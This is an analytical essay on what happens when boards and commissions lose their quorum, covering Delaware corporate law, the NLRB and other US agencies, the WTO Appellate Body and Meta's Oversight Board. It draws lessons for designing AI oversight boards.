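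Section 204 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets the board ratify its own defective act. The directors pass a resolution that identifies the act, its date and what was wrong with it. The resolution needs the quorum and votes that the act would require now, or those required at the time of the act if they were higher. A lone director on a three-seat board therefore cannot ratify what he did alone. The company must notify its shareholders, who have 120 days to challenge the ratification. If the ratification stands, the act is treated as valid from its original date.

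Section 205 lets the Court of Chancery validate the act instead. Directors and shareholders can apply, including people whose only shares are the disputed ones, and Farley did. The company replied that it had no power to issue shares without a quorum, so there was nothing to repair. Laster disagreed, reasoning that a Delaware company always has the power to issue shares and pay its officers. In his view, the lack of a quorum meant only that nobody had properly authorised the company to use that power, and the court could cure that defect.

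Farley's shares and salary were therefore invalid, but Laster left open whether the court should validate them after a trial. The evidence for the salary was weak, since Farley had not recorded it in any minutes or written consent. Validation would also have cured only the missing quorum, so to collect the salary, Farley would still have had to prove that his deal with himself was fair.

A company cannot use the repair law to ratify a decision that someone with the right to refuse it has refused. In *Nguyen v. View*, a 2017 case that Laster discusses, a company needed its founder's consent to a round of financing because he held most of its common stock. He signed a consent that he could withdraw within seven days. He withdrew it, but the company had already completed the financing, and it later raised more than $500 million in further rounds. The court held that the company could not treat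 his refusal as a missing formality and ratify the financing afterwards.

This distinction meant that Levy's resignation worked against anyone who shared his view. While he was a director, his refusal to issue the shares counted as a rejection, which the court could not repair. Once he had resigned, he "no longer had the ability to deprive Farley of authority", as Laster put it, and the court could validate Farley's decision. Directors who resign in protest, often to stop a decision, may therefore make it easier for a Delaware court to validate it.

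### When there are no shareholders

Most Delaware nonprofits, including the OpenAI Foundation, are nonstock corporations, which have no shares. For these corporations, the Delaware Code's *§ 114. Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) replaces "stockholders" with "members". The members may be a large outside group, such as an association's subscribers, or the directors themselves, as they were under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws.

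If the directors are the only members, there is no outside check, because the people who can remove a director, demand an election or ask for a custodian are all on the board. If the last director dies, an officer can still ask the court to order an election, but there would probably be no one to vote in it. Anyone who seeks a custodian for a charity must send a copy of the application to Delaware's Attorney General within a week, but section 226 gives the Attorney General no power to choose directors.

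The quorum rules are also looser for nonstock corporations. The charter can set the board's quorum below one third, so one director out of nine could lawfully decide for the whole board. The default quorum for meetings of members is one third of current members, so it falls as members leave.

The sole remaining director of a nonstock corporation, if also its sole remaining member, could apparently avoid the result in Farley's case by signing a consent that cuts the board to one seat. Members can amend the bylaws, which usually set the number of seats, and they can do so by written consent with only as many signatures as they would need votes at a meeting that every member attended. The director would then be a quorum and could run the organisation alone. Farley could not do this because the power to amend his company's bylaws had passed to the shareholders when he lost his quorum. A charter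 can prevent this by fixing the number of seats itself.

Nonprofits also could not use the repair provisions when Bigler and Zeberkiewicz wrote *Restoring Equity* (2014). Lawmakers had designed sections 204 and 205 mainly for defects in shares, and nonstock corporations have no shares. A nonprofit board that discovers it acted without a quorum may have to make the decision again, with no assurance that the new decision will count from the original date. An oversight board could therefore find that its vote to stop a release was never binding.

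### A power to appoint and little else

When too few directors remain for a quorum, Delaware lets them fill the empty seats but not run the company. If Farley's signature had been enough, someone would have had to sue him for disloyalty to undo the share issue, and he could have kept the shares by proving that the deal was fair. The limit also gives the remaining directors a reason to fill the seats, because they can do little else until they do. Their power to appoint keeps a self-perpetuating board from being permanently paralyzed, since no outsider could restore its quorum.

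The obvious danger is that the remaining director will appoint allies. Farley's candidates included his personal tax lawyer, whose firm was to receive ten million shares, and the scientist who was to receive twenty million. Appointing either would have given him a quorum. With two directors present, both would have had to agree to any action, so an independent appointee could have blocked him, but he was free to choose someone who wouldn't.

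A few people can gain more on a larger board. Suppose three directors remain on a nine-seat board and they disagree two to one. The two can fill all six empty seats. They need only two recruits to restore the quorum of five, and they have a majority if one of those recruits votes with them.

Section 141(f) allows people who are not yet directors to sign a written consent that takes effect within sixty days, provided they are directors by then. A sole remaining director could collect signatures from the intended recruits, appoint them, and have a unanimous decision the same day, so the quorum requirement would delay the capture of the board by only a few hours.

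In a company with shareholders, directors appointed by whoever remains on the board may not keep their seats, because holders of 10% of the shares can seek an election and holders of a majority can remove them. A nonprofit may have nobody outside the board who can do either.

The limit on a remnant's powers also affects an oversight board differently from an ordinary one. When a company's board loses its quorum, its officers keep the authority they already had. Farley, for example, remained the principal executive officer of Applied Energetics even though he could not act as its board. At an AI company whose board holds only a veto, the executives could go on training and releasing models while the board could do nothing except look for new members.

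Section 223 applies only where the charter and bylaws do not provide otherwise, so companies can write a different rule. They could let the remaining directors make temporary appointments and leave permanent ones to an outside body, or let them keep a veto while they look for new members. Such a clause is safer in the charter than in the bylaws, because many boards can amend their own bylaws, and a board that the remaining directors had filled with allies could delete the clause.

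## US agencies that lost their quorum

Unlike the sole remaining director of a Delaware company, the remaining members of a US federal commission usually can't appoint colleagues to restore a quorum. The President nominates new members and the Senate confirms them, so a commission that loses its quorum depends on politicians who may prefer to leave it without one.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) has lost its quorum several times. It oversees union elections in private companies and decides complaints that employers or unions have broken labour law. An administrative judge hears each complaint first, and either side can appeal the ruling to the board. The ruling does not bind them until the appeal ends. An employer who loses before the judge may therefore benefit when the board lacks a quorum and can't decide the appeal.

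### Two members and almost 600 cases

Congress created the National Labor Relations Board in 1935 with three seats and a quorum of two. In 1947 it added two seats and raised the quorum to three. It also allowed the board to delegate its powers to groups of at least three members, so that more than one panel could decide cases at once. Two members are a quorum of such a group.

By December 2007 one of the five seats was empty, and two of the four members held temporary appointments that were about to expire. Their departure would leave Wilma Liebman, a Democrat, and Peter Schaumber, a Republican, one short of a quorum. On 20 December the four members delegated all the board's powers to a three-member group of Liebman, Schaumber and Peter Kirsanow, one of the two about to leave. The delegation took effect on 28 December, and Kirsanow's appointment ended on the 31st.

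Liebman and Schaumber then continued deciding cases as a two-member quorum of a three-member group with one seat vacant. A 2003 Justice Department opinion supported this practice. The delegation was to end when the board had three members again, which happened in March 2010.

The two remaining members of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a Democrat and a Republican, decided almost 600 cases in 27 months. They could rule only when both agreed. Liebman, one of the two, said in a statement that they had acted to prevent a shutdown and had "brought finality to labor disputes" (NLRB, 2010).

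Losing parties challenged dozens of these decisions. One challenger, New Process Steel, had stopped recognising a union at its Indiana plant, and the two members had ordered it to honour a contract with the union. Five federal appeals courts accepted the two-member arrangement and one rejected it. The Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four in *New Process Steel, L. P. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2010).

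Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a group holding the board's powers must keep three members. Otherwise a board could put a third member in the group one minute before her term ended, and the other two could run the agency indefinitely. If Congress had wanted that, it could have kept the quorum of two. As further support, he noted that the board had issued no decisions when it shrank to two members for about two months in 1993–94 and a month in 2001–02.

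Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, relied on a clause stating that a vacancy "shall not impair the right of the remaining members" to use the board's powers. Both sides agreed that two members of a group could decide a case if the third was disqualified from it. Kennedy saw no reason to treat an empty seat differently, since a quorum depends on how many members take part, whatever the reason for the others' absence. He pointed to federal appeals courts, where two judges can finish a case if the third dies. The majority replied that such a panel has only one case to finish, whereas this group held all the board's powers over cases that arose long after Kirsanow left.

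Some history also supported the dissenters. Between 1935 and 1947, two-member boards issued nearly 500 decisions while the third seat was empty. Kennedy conceded that Congress probably never expected two people to run a five-seat board for more than two years, but he thought it even less likely that Congress wanted the board to stop work for that long.

Both sides had to guess because the statute did not specify what happens to a delegation when the people who hold it leave. A charter can specify this in one sentence. The majority's example of the one-minute member is a good reason to do so, because the quorum becomes almost optional if a delegation survives any number of departures.

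When the ruling came, 74 other cases raising the same question were pending in the courts. The board had four members by then and began deciding cases again. Cary (2010), in *NLRB Issues First Decisions in Remanded Cases*, reported on the first four decisions, which all upheld the original result without dissent. He suggested that the ruling's main effect might be delay.

Those four cases are weak evidence that a third member makes no difference. Liebman and Schaumber both sat on the new panels and had already agreed on the outcome, so the third member could not have outvoted them. A third member might have mattered more in the cases the two left undecided because they disagreed.

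### Getting round the Senate

The appointments that restored the quorum in 2010 were recess appointments. The Constitution allows the President to fill a seat temporarily, without a Senate vote, while the Senate is in recess. The Senate can prevent this by holding brief sessions to avoid a full recess. In December 2011 it resolved to hold such sessions every Tuesday and Friday into January, with "no business" at any of them.

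President Obama treated these sessions as a formality. On 4 January 2012, between a Tuesday session and a Friday one, he appointed three members to the NLRB. One had waited about a year for a Senate vote and the other two only a few weeks.

Noel Canning, a Pepsi-Cola distributor in a dispute with the board over a union contract, argued that the three appointments were invalid, which would leave the board with two lawful members and no quorum. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the appointments were invalid. The break between the two Senate sessions lasted three days, and the Court held that a break of less than ten days is presumptively too short for a recess appointment. It also held that the Senate is in session when it says it is, provided it can do business under its own rules. The Senate had passed a bill during one of these sessions,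 although no business was planned.

The ruling left the Senate with an easy way to keep seats empty. It also meant that, for the second time in five years, the NLRB had spent months issuing orders without a valid quorum. The chairman promised to deal with the returned cases within a year. The board finished on 26 June 2015, exactly a year after the ruling, having issued 103 new decisions, according to the NLRB's *Information on Decisions Issued by January 4, 2012 Board Member Appointees*.

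Both attempts to keep the board working failed in the same way. The members in 2007 and the President in 2012 each acted on a plausible reading of the rules, which the courts took more than two years to reject. Workers and companies relied on the board's orders in the meantime. An oversight board that improvises a quorum may also learn years later that its decisions were invalid, particularly if the company it oversees has the money to litigate.

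### The board without Gwynne Wilcox

In January 2025 the NLRB had two empty seats and three members: Marvin Kaplan, a Republican, and David Prouty and Gwynne Wilcox, both Democrats. President Trump dismissed Wilcox shortly after taking office. The law protected her from removal without cause, but the administration argued that this protection was unconstitutional. Her dismissal left the board with two members, one short of a quorum, and this time it had not delegated its powers to a three-member group.

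Wilcox sued and a judge reinstated her, but the Supreme Court soon suspended the ruling while the case continued. Kaplan's term ended in August. NLRB members cannot stay on after their terms expire, so Prouty was the only member left. By then the backlog had passed 400 cases, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Practical NLRB Advisor Issue 29* (2025).

According to Taft's *Agency Update*, Trump did not nominate anyone for the empty seats until 17 July. The Senate voted 53 to 43 on 18 December to confirm James Murphy and Scott Mayer in a package with other labour officials (Bloomberg Law, *NLRB Regains Quorum as Senate Confirms Trump Labor Slate*, 2025). They took their seats on 7 January 2026. Apart from Wilcox's brief return, the board had gone more than eleven months without a quorum.

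Trump didn't need to remove Wilcox to get a Republican majority. If he had filled the two empty seats with Republicans, they and Kaplan would have outnumbered the Democrats three to two, and the board would have kept its quorum throughout. He would have had to fill Kaplan's seat in August, but he could have done so because his party controlled the Senate. It is hard to tell from the dates whether the administration wanted a long stoppage or just didn't mind one.

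Murphy and Mayer soon used their majority to revive a rule from Trump's first term that makes it harder to hold companies responsible for contract and franchise workers. They could not easily overturn the board's precedents, because by tradition that takes three votes. Wiessner (2026), in *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control*, reported that Republicans gained a third vote on 7 August, when the Senate confirmed James Macy. The Senate also gave Prouty a second term that day.

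By custom, the President's party holds three of the NLRB's five seats, so a Republican majority is normal under a Republican President. But those three Republicans now form a quorum by themselves.

### Three other agencies

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, needs two of its three members to decide a case. It lost its quorum in January 2017, when one of its two remaining members left. The last member, Mark Robbins, kept reading files and recording votes that could not count. When his term ended, he stayed for the extra year the law allows, but no successor arrived. After he left in early 2019, the board had no members for three years.

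The board regained a quorum in March 2022, with about 3,800 cases waiting. It had lacked one because members' terms ended and two Presidents and the Senate failed to fill the seats, not because anyone was dismissed. During the lapse, administrative judges kept hearing new appeals, and employees who lost could go straight to a federal court. The people who suffered most were those whose cases had already reached the board or who needed it to correct a judge's mistake.

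The Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which one party can hold no more than three, and needs four votes for most important decisions. It can deadlock even with every seat filled, and when only four members are in office, any one of them can block such a decision. A resignation at the end of August 2019 left it with three members and no quorum. It regained its quorum in mid-2020, with more than 300 enforcement cases pending, but lost it again within weeks when another commissioner resigned. The quorum was restored that December.

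Delay can determine the outcome of such cases, because the government generally has five years to seek a penalty. The commission lost its quorum again in the spring of 2025, after Trump dismissed one commissioner and two others resigned.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the most similar of these agencies to an AI oversight board, because it monitors powerful organisations and reports on them. The board has five seats and reviews how surveillance by US intelligence agencies affects civil liberties. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democrats, one of whom was already about to leave. That left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, on a board that needs three for a quorum.

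The privacy board has no queue of appeals, so its backlog is harder to see. The Record reported that the board could not open or close a project without a quorum. The loss of its quorum also affected Europeans, because their governments consider US oversight of surveillance when deciding whether companies may send personal data to the United States. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed Democrats, worried about the future of this data-transfer arrangement in an interview for Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025).

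| Agency | Seats | Members needed | Period without a quorum | Main cause | Work held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor board | 5 | 3 | January 2008 to March 2010 | Appointments ran out | Almost 600 cases decided without authority |
| Labor board | 5 | 3 | January 2025 to January 2026, with a brief interruption | Removal | Hundreds of cases |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | 3 | 2 | January 2017 to March 2022 | Terms ended | About 3,800 cases |
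| Federal Election Commission | 6 | 4 | September 2019 to December 2020, with a short break | Resignations | More than 300 enforcement cases |
| Privacy board | 5 | 3 | From January 2025 | Removals | All new projects |

Holdover clauses did little to help any of these agencies keep a quorum. Robbins stayed on the merit board for his extra year, but its vacancies lasted three years beyond that. Election commissioners can stay indefinitely, and by 2019 all those in office were past the end of their terms, but that didn't stop them from resigning. Privacy board members can stay for up to a year after their terms end, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). A member whom the President has dismissed cannot use that extra time.

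### Leaving the work to staff

At the NLRB, delegation to a group of members failed because the group shrank with the board, while delegation to staff has lasted better. One appeals court had held that all delegated power lapses once the board loses its quorum. The majority in *New Process Steel* declined to adopt that rule and said its ruling did not cast doubt on earlier delegations to the general counsel and the regional directors, who run the agency's local offices.

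The agency relied on those delegations in 2025. Staff continued to investigate complaints and process requests for union elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *How the Federal Labor Board Functions Without Quorum* (2025). Prouty told a conference of lawyers that "you still have to meet your deadlines".

Employers that lost union elections argued that National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) officials couldn't use power delegated by a board that was unable to act. At least nine companies, including the outdoor retailer REI, had raised this argument by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Companies Dispute NLRB Officials’ Power When Board Lacks Quorum* (2025). But they had to raise it with the board, which couldn't rule on it until it had a quorum again.

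Eight days after its quorum returned, the board ruled in a case brought by Satellite Healthcare. It held that regional directors keep their authority when the board has no quorum, as Proskauer's *The Board Is Back* (2026) explains. A court might still disagree, because the board was ruling on its own arrangements.

Staff can continue routine work, but they are mostly limited to what the board wanted before it lost its quorum. Williams said she could continue the privacy board's existing projects and publish both staff reports and her own. Nobody could start an inquiry into a new surveillance programme. An AI oversight board would reach this limit sooner than most boards, because each new model may require a decision that no earlier vote covered.

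Delegation also moves power towards whoever controls the staff. The NLRB's general counsel is a presidential appointee, and the Senate confirmed a new one in the same package as Murphy and Mayer. If an AI company employed its oversight board's staff, delegating the board's powers to them would give those powers to the company.

A narrower delegation would be safer. The board could decide in advance that, if it loses its quorum, staff it hires itself may demand documents and maintain an existing hold on a model, but may not approve anything. One feature worth copying from the labor board's 2007 delegation is that it ended automatically once the board had enough members again.

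### How removal can paralyse a board or capture it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also lost members in 2025, but it kept working. It began the year with three Democrats and two Republicans. Lina Khan, a Democrat, resigned after Trump replaced her as chair, as is customary, which left the commission split two to two. In March Trump dismissed the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

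The FTC's quorum shrinks as members leave, so after dismissals the two remaining Republicans could exercise the whole commission's powers. The labor board's quorum is fixed at three, so dismissing one member left it unable to make decisions. The quorum rule therefore affects whether a President can use dismissals to give one faction control of an agency or to stop its work.

*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* was the main obstacle to such dismissals for ninety years. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the law required. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mostly like that of a court or a legislature, so Congress could bar the President from dismissing commissioners merely because he disagreed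 with them.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled what was left of that decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who must be able to remove the officials who use it on his behalf. The majority considered the FTC's work executive because the agency makes binding rules, enforces some 80 statutes and sues companies in federal court. Slaughter's lawyers argued that Congress may set reasonable limits on removal. The majority answered that such a test would let Congress take most of the government out of the President's control.

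Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution has no clause on the removal of such officials and that the ruling upset a practice dating to 1887. The majority had set the Federal Reserve apart because of its history, and she asked why it should be exempt.

Some protection against removal without cause survives, but its extent is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the *Cook* ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. The Court also left open whether the protection still applies to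 specialised courts such as the Tax Court and to agencies with no executive power.

The labor board will probably not qualify for an exception. The law protecting its members is almost identical to the one the Court struck down, and the Court had already indicated in Wilcox's case that the board exercises considerable executive power. Wilcox's request that the Court hear her case was still pending in August 2026.

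The privacy board has a better argument on that point because it mostly reviews and advises, but its statute doesn't expressly protect members from removal. A judge found in May 2025 that the board's design implied some protection. The D.C. Circuit suspended the judge's order in July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), and later put the case on hold to wait for *Slaughter*.

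*Slaughter* would probably also apply to an AI regulator like those proposed in several 2026 bills, if Congress gave it a multi-member commission with power over companies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum and supermajority rules instead of protecting commissioners from removal. Most commissions reserve some seats for the minority party, so a high enough voting threshold would require at least one minority-party commissioner to agree.

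A voting threshold that requires minority-party support works only while minority members are in office. Suppose a five-seat commission has three members from the President's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act. The President can dismiss both minority members, leaving three who cannot use the agency's powers. That would deter a President who wanted to use those powers, but not one who wanted the agency to do nothing. If the threshold were four fifths of the members in office, the three could act alone, as the two Republicans at the FTC did.

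### Are strict quorums worth the risk?

The usual defence of a strict quorum is that a few people should not speak for a body that Congress or a founder meant to be larger. Stevens quoted *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual on running meetings, which describes the quorum as a protection against "totally unrepresentative action". Losing parties may also accept a decision more readily if several members with different views have heard the case.

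Requiring a minimum number of members only roughly ensures that a quorum includes different views. Liebman and Schaumber were one short of a quorum, but they came from opposing parties and had to agree on every case. In August 2026, the labor board's three Republicans could form a quorum without Prouty. A board that wants several viewpoints represented could change its quorum rule, for example to require at least one member from each of two appointing bodies. However, either appointing body could then stop the board by leaving its seats empty.

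Critics say strict quorums let an appointer disable an agency by doing nothing. The Merit Systems Protection Board was paralyzed for five years for lack of a quorum, though nobody had decided to abolish it. To close the board openly, Congress would have had to pass a law, and its members would have had to defend their votes. During the same years, the United States also disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by blocking appointments to it.

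The FTC's experience with a relaxed quorum is not reassuring, though. Under the relaxed rule, Trump gained full control of the commission by dismissing two people. With a strict quorum, he would have had to fill at least one seat before the commission could act, and the Senate would have had a say.

The labor board's cases support a fixed quorum for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as overturning a precedent or approving a dangerous product, but much less so for keeping existing protections in force. Most of the workers who waited through 2025 needed someone with authority to decide whether an employer had broken existing rules, rather than new labour policy.

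None of the four agencies had a rule that penalized the people responsible for filling seats if they failed to act. A charter could pass the choice to somebody else if an appointer misses a deadline. This would be difficult to do for federal agencies because the Constitution has the President nominate their senior officials, but private oversight boards don't have that constraint.

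## Bodies that decide in small panels: the WTO Appellate Body and Meta's Oversight Board

A board that needs most of its members for every decision is easy to paralyse. A body that draws a few members from a pool for each case should be sturdier, because a resignation only makes the pool smaller. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has had an appeals court of this kind, the Appellate Body, since 1995. Facebook, now called Meta, used the same idea for its Oversight Board, which began reviewing the company's decisions about users' posts in 2020. The Appellate Body had no members left by the end of 2020, while the Oversight Board still issues rulings.

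### Seven judges, three at a time

When one government accuses another of breaking WTO rules, a temporary panel of experts decides the case first. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Three members hear each appeal. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and the first appointments staggered the terms so they would not all end together.

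On paper, this design is robust. Five members must leave before the Appellate Body has too few judges to hear a case, compared with three at the US labor board. When every seat is filled, there are 35 possible groups of three, so governments can't easily predict who will hear an appeal.

The weakness is how the seats are filled. The WTO's members, now 166, appoint the judges together in a committee called the Dispute Settlement Body. They decide by consensus, so any government at the meeting can block an appointment by formally objecting.

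The same committee adopts a ruling unless every government present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The negotiators who created the WTO chose this rule because the losing side could block rulings under the previous system, but they still let any one government block the appointment of a judge.

### How the seats emptied

In 2016, the Obama administration refused Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, a second term on the Appellate Body because it disagreed with rulings he had joined. Governments filled his seat that year with another South Korean, Hyun Chong Kim. From 2017, the Trump administration blocked the selection of any new judges, and the Biden administration continued the block.

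| Date | Departure | Members left | Possible groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández's second term ended | 6 | 20 |
| August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim resigned | 5 | 10 |
| December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche's second term ended | 4 | 4 |
| September 2018 | Shree Servansing's first term ended without renewal | 3 | 1 |
| December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia's and Thomas Graham's second terms ended | 1 | 0 |
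| November 2020 | Hong Zhao's term ended | 0 | 0 |

Kim left unexpectedly to become South Korea's trade minister. The other six judges left on dates set years in advance, so a government could stop the Appellate Body by objecting to new appointments and waiting for terms to end.

The pool let the Appellate Body take new appeals for 29 months after the first seat emptied, which gave governments a chance to negotiate. But from October 2018 only three judges were available for new appeals, and if one had been recused, nobody could have replaced them.

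### The American objections

US complaints about the Appellate Body predated the Trump administration, and other governments shared some of them. The Office of the US Trade Representative set them out in a February 2020 report. The treaty gives the Appellate Body at most 90 days to decide an appeal, and the judges had exceeded that limit for years without asking the parties. The Office also accused them of reviewing facts when they should have ruled only on law, giving opinions on unnecessary questions, and treating their own past rulings as binding precedent. The United States had lost a series of cases about how it calculates duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices, and it argued that the judges had invented obligations that no government had accepted.

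A government with such a complaint had few ways to pursue it. WTO members can overrule an interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but they have never done so. Refusing to appoint judges was the only form of pressure a government could apply alone.

The United States also objected to a rule that the Appellate Body wrote for itself, which let judges whose terms had ended finish any appeal already assigned to them if the Appellate Body agreed. The United States argued that only governments can decide who serves as a judge, and that the court was extending its own members' terms.

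Such a rule is practical because replacing a judge halfway through a case may mean hearing it again. It is also much narrower than an ordinary holdover clause because the departing judge takes no new cases, a distinction the majority in *New Process Steel* also drew. But the United States had a point about who should grant the extension, since a court that decides how long its own members stay takes over part of the appointers' job.

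In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a compromise. Judges would take no new appeals in the last 60 days of their terms, and could stay after their terms ended to finish a case only if the hearing had already happened. The search for a successor would start automatically 180 days before a term ended. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that restating the rules would not make the judges follow them. The draft would not have ended the veto, because appointments would still have needed consensus.

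The disputed practice continued after the court could no longer take new cases. Judges whose terms had ended in December 2019 helped to finish several appeals in 2020, the last in June.

### Appeals with nobody to hear them

Losing governments can still appeal to the Appellate Body, even though it has no members. The treaty does not let the Dispute Settlement Body adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so the appeal blocks the ruling indefinitely. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void", and about thirty appeals were waiting by the end of 2024. The practice gives losing governments back the veto that the WTO's founders had tried to abolish. Employers who lost before the US labor board's judges benefited in the same way when the board had no quorum.

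Indonesia used this option in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States used it too in February 2026, when it appealed against a ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act. At the same meeting, the United States blocked a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the seats.

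*DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States had blocked that proposal 97 times by 22 May 2026. All seven seats were still empty. The committee's new chair, the Brazilian ambassador Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, wanted to revive reform talks, and Third World Network later reported that he had opened them.

Some governments have built a substitute for the Appellate Body, called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The WTO's rules let two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree, and MPIA members promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals in disputes among themselves. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal. They aim to finish within 90 days, which addresses one of the American complaints.

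Forty-seven WTO members, counting EU countries separately, announced the arrangement on 30 April 2020, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*. Membership has since grown. The United Kingdom decided to join in June 2025 because it saw "no immediate prospect of the impasse being resolved", according to a trade strategy quoted in IELP Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025). The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026), a ministers' statement from March, lists 34 participants, counting the EU once. They include China, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States, India or Indonesia.

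The arrangement has heard few appeals. Its first award, in December 2022, settled a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. The second, which Aceris Law discusses, came in July 2025 and concerned China's treatment of intellectual property. Governments that can't block a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body may be more willing to settle or accept the first ruling, so the small number of appeals doesn't prove that the arrangement has failed.

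Much of the writing on the arrangement comes from people close to it. Joost Pauwelyn, one of its first ten arbitrators, describes its procedures in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (2023). Van den Bossche, whose seat on the Appellate Body became vacant in 2017, co-wrote a paper on how to improve the arrangement. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years and hope the arrangement will one day cover every WTO member. For now it binds only members that choose to join, and a government that wants to keep the option of ignoring rulings has no reason to do so.

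A bolder remedy is to appoint judges without consensus. *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* argues that the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministers' meetings, could lawfully appoint them by majority vote, and suggests appointing fewer than seven so that governments seeking reform would keep some leverage. Three judges would be enough to hear appeals, though a single departure would stop the court again. Governments have not tried this. Outvoting the largest economy on who may judge it could harm the WTO more than restoring the court would help, and many smaller members value their own vetoes.

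### Meta's board: a pool with no fixed size

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company unless following them would break the law, but its broader recommendations do not.

Facebook originally planned for forty members (*Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, 2019). When it consulted the public, some people thought forty was too few for the caseload, others thought it was too many to manage, and one suggestion was forty-one, to avoid ties (Facebook, 2019). The charter that the Oversight Board (2023) published in February 2023 allows eleven to forty members.

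The board started with 20 members in 2020 and reached 23 in 2022, when it announced new members from Egypt, Mexico and the United States. It has never come close to 40. A single resignation matters little to a body like this. For example, when Pamela Karlan, a law professor, left in early 2021 to join the US Justice Department, the board went on deciding cases and named her successor, Suzanne Nossel, within a few months.

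The charter sets a range for the board's size, so the board has no fixed number of seats to fill. The June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) set the quorum for general business at a majority of members, and a majority of those present decides. A board of 23 therefore needs twelve members for a quorum and can pass a motion with as few as seven votes. If the board shrank to eleven, four votes could be enough.

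The charter does not specify what happens if the board has fewer than eleven members. Under the bylaws, if the board loses all its members from one of seven world regions, it may keep working but must restore the balance within six months. A similar clause for the minimum size would settle whether ten members can still issue a binding ruling.

Five members of Meta's Oversight Board hear a standard case. Staff assign them at random from those available and eligible, with at least one from the region most affected. All five must take part and vote. If one can't attend, the others wait or staff find a replacement. Finding one is easy with a pool of twenty, but would have been impossible for the Appellate Body in 2019.

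A drawback of drawing panels at random is that a minority of the pool will sometimes be a majority of the panel. Suppose eight of 23 members hold a view that the other fifteen reject. Ignoring the regional requirement, the eight would have at least three of the five seats in about 21% of cases. On a full Appellate Body, three like-minded judges out of seven would be a majority in 13 of the 35 possible three-judge groups.

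Meta's board has a check on unrepresentative panels. Every member sees a standard panel's draft before publication, and a majority of the whole board can send the case to a new panel. The board skips this vote in urgent cases, which it must decide within thirty days, so an unrepresentative panel is most likely to prevail in those cases. The Appellate Body's judges discussed cases with one another, but the three assigned to an appeal had the final say.

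Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve up to three three-year terms, with staggered starting dates. They largely choose their own successors. Meta and the public can suggest candidates, and a committee of members interviews them. The board then votes on each candidate and sends those who win a majority to the trustees of a separate trust for appointment. Trustees can remove a member only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about a post.

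### The trust in between

Facebook set up the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 so that the company would not pay or appoint the board's members directly. Meta, as the company is now called, appoints the trustees. A trust also appoints some of Anthropic's directors, but its trustees choose their own successors.

The trust agreement, as amended in December 2025, provides for three to six individual trustees and a corporate trustee that handles the money (Oversight Board, 2026). Six individual trustees were serving in June 2025. Meta may leave seats empty as long as three trustees remain, but it must appoint more if the number falls below three.

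The agreement handles vacancies better than most of the rules that failed elsewhere. A resignation that would leave fewer than three trustees takes effect only when a successor accepts the job. If death or removal takes the number below three, the remaining trustees keep all their powers. If Meta hasn't named a successor after 90 days, any trustee can ask a court to appoint one. The Appellate Body had no such way to fill a seat when the appointer refused.

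The rules on removal protect the trustees much less. Meta can, without cause, tell a trustee to resign during the last six months of any term, and again during an opening period of each later term. The December 2025 amendment apparently lengthened that opening period from six months to twelve, although the published text runs the old and new figures together. If twelve is right, Meta can dismiss a trustee at will for half of every three-year term, and no trustee is safe for more than eighteen months at a stretch. Meta could therefore replace all six within eighteen months.

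Meta can also remove a trustee if anyone makes a formal complaint to law enforcement accusing the trustee of gross negligence or certain other misconduct. The agreement does not require the accusation to be true. Meta picks the trustees' chair, who breaks ties, so three of six trustees can prevail if the chair is one of them.

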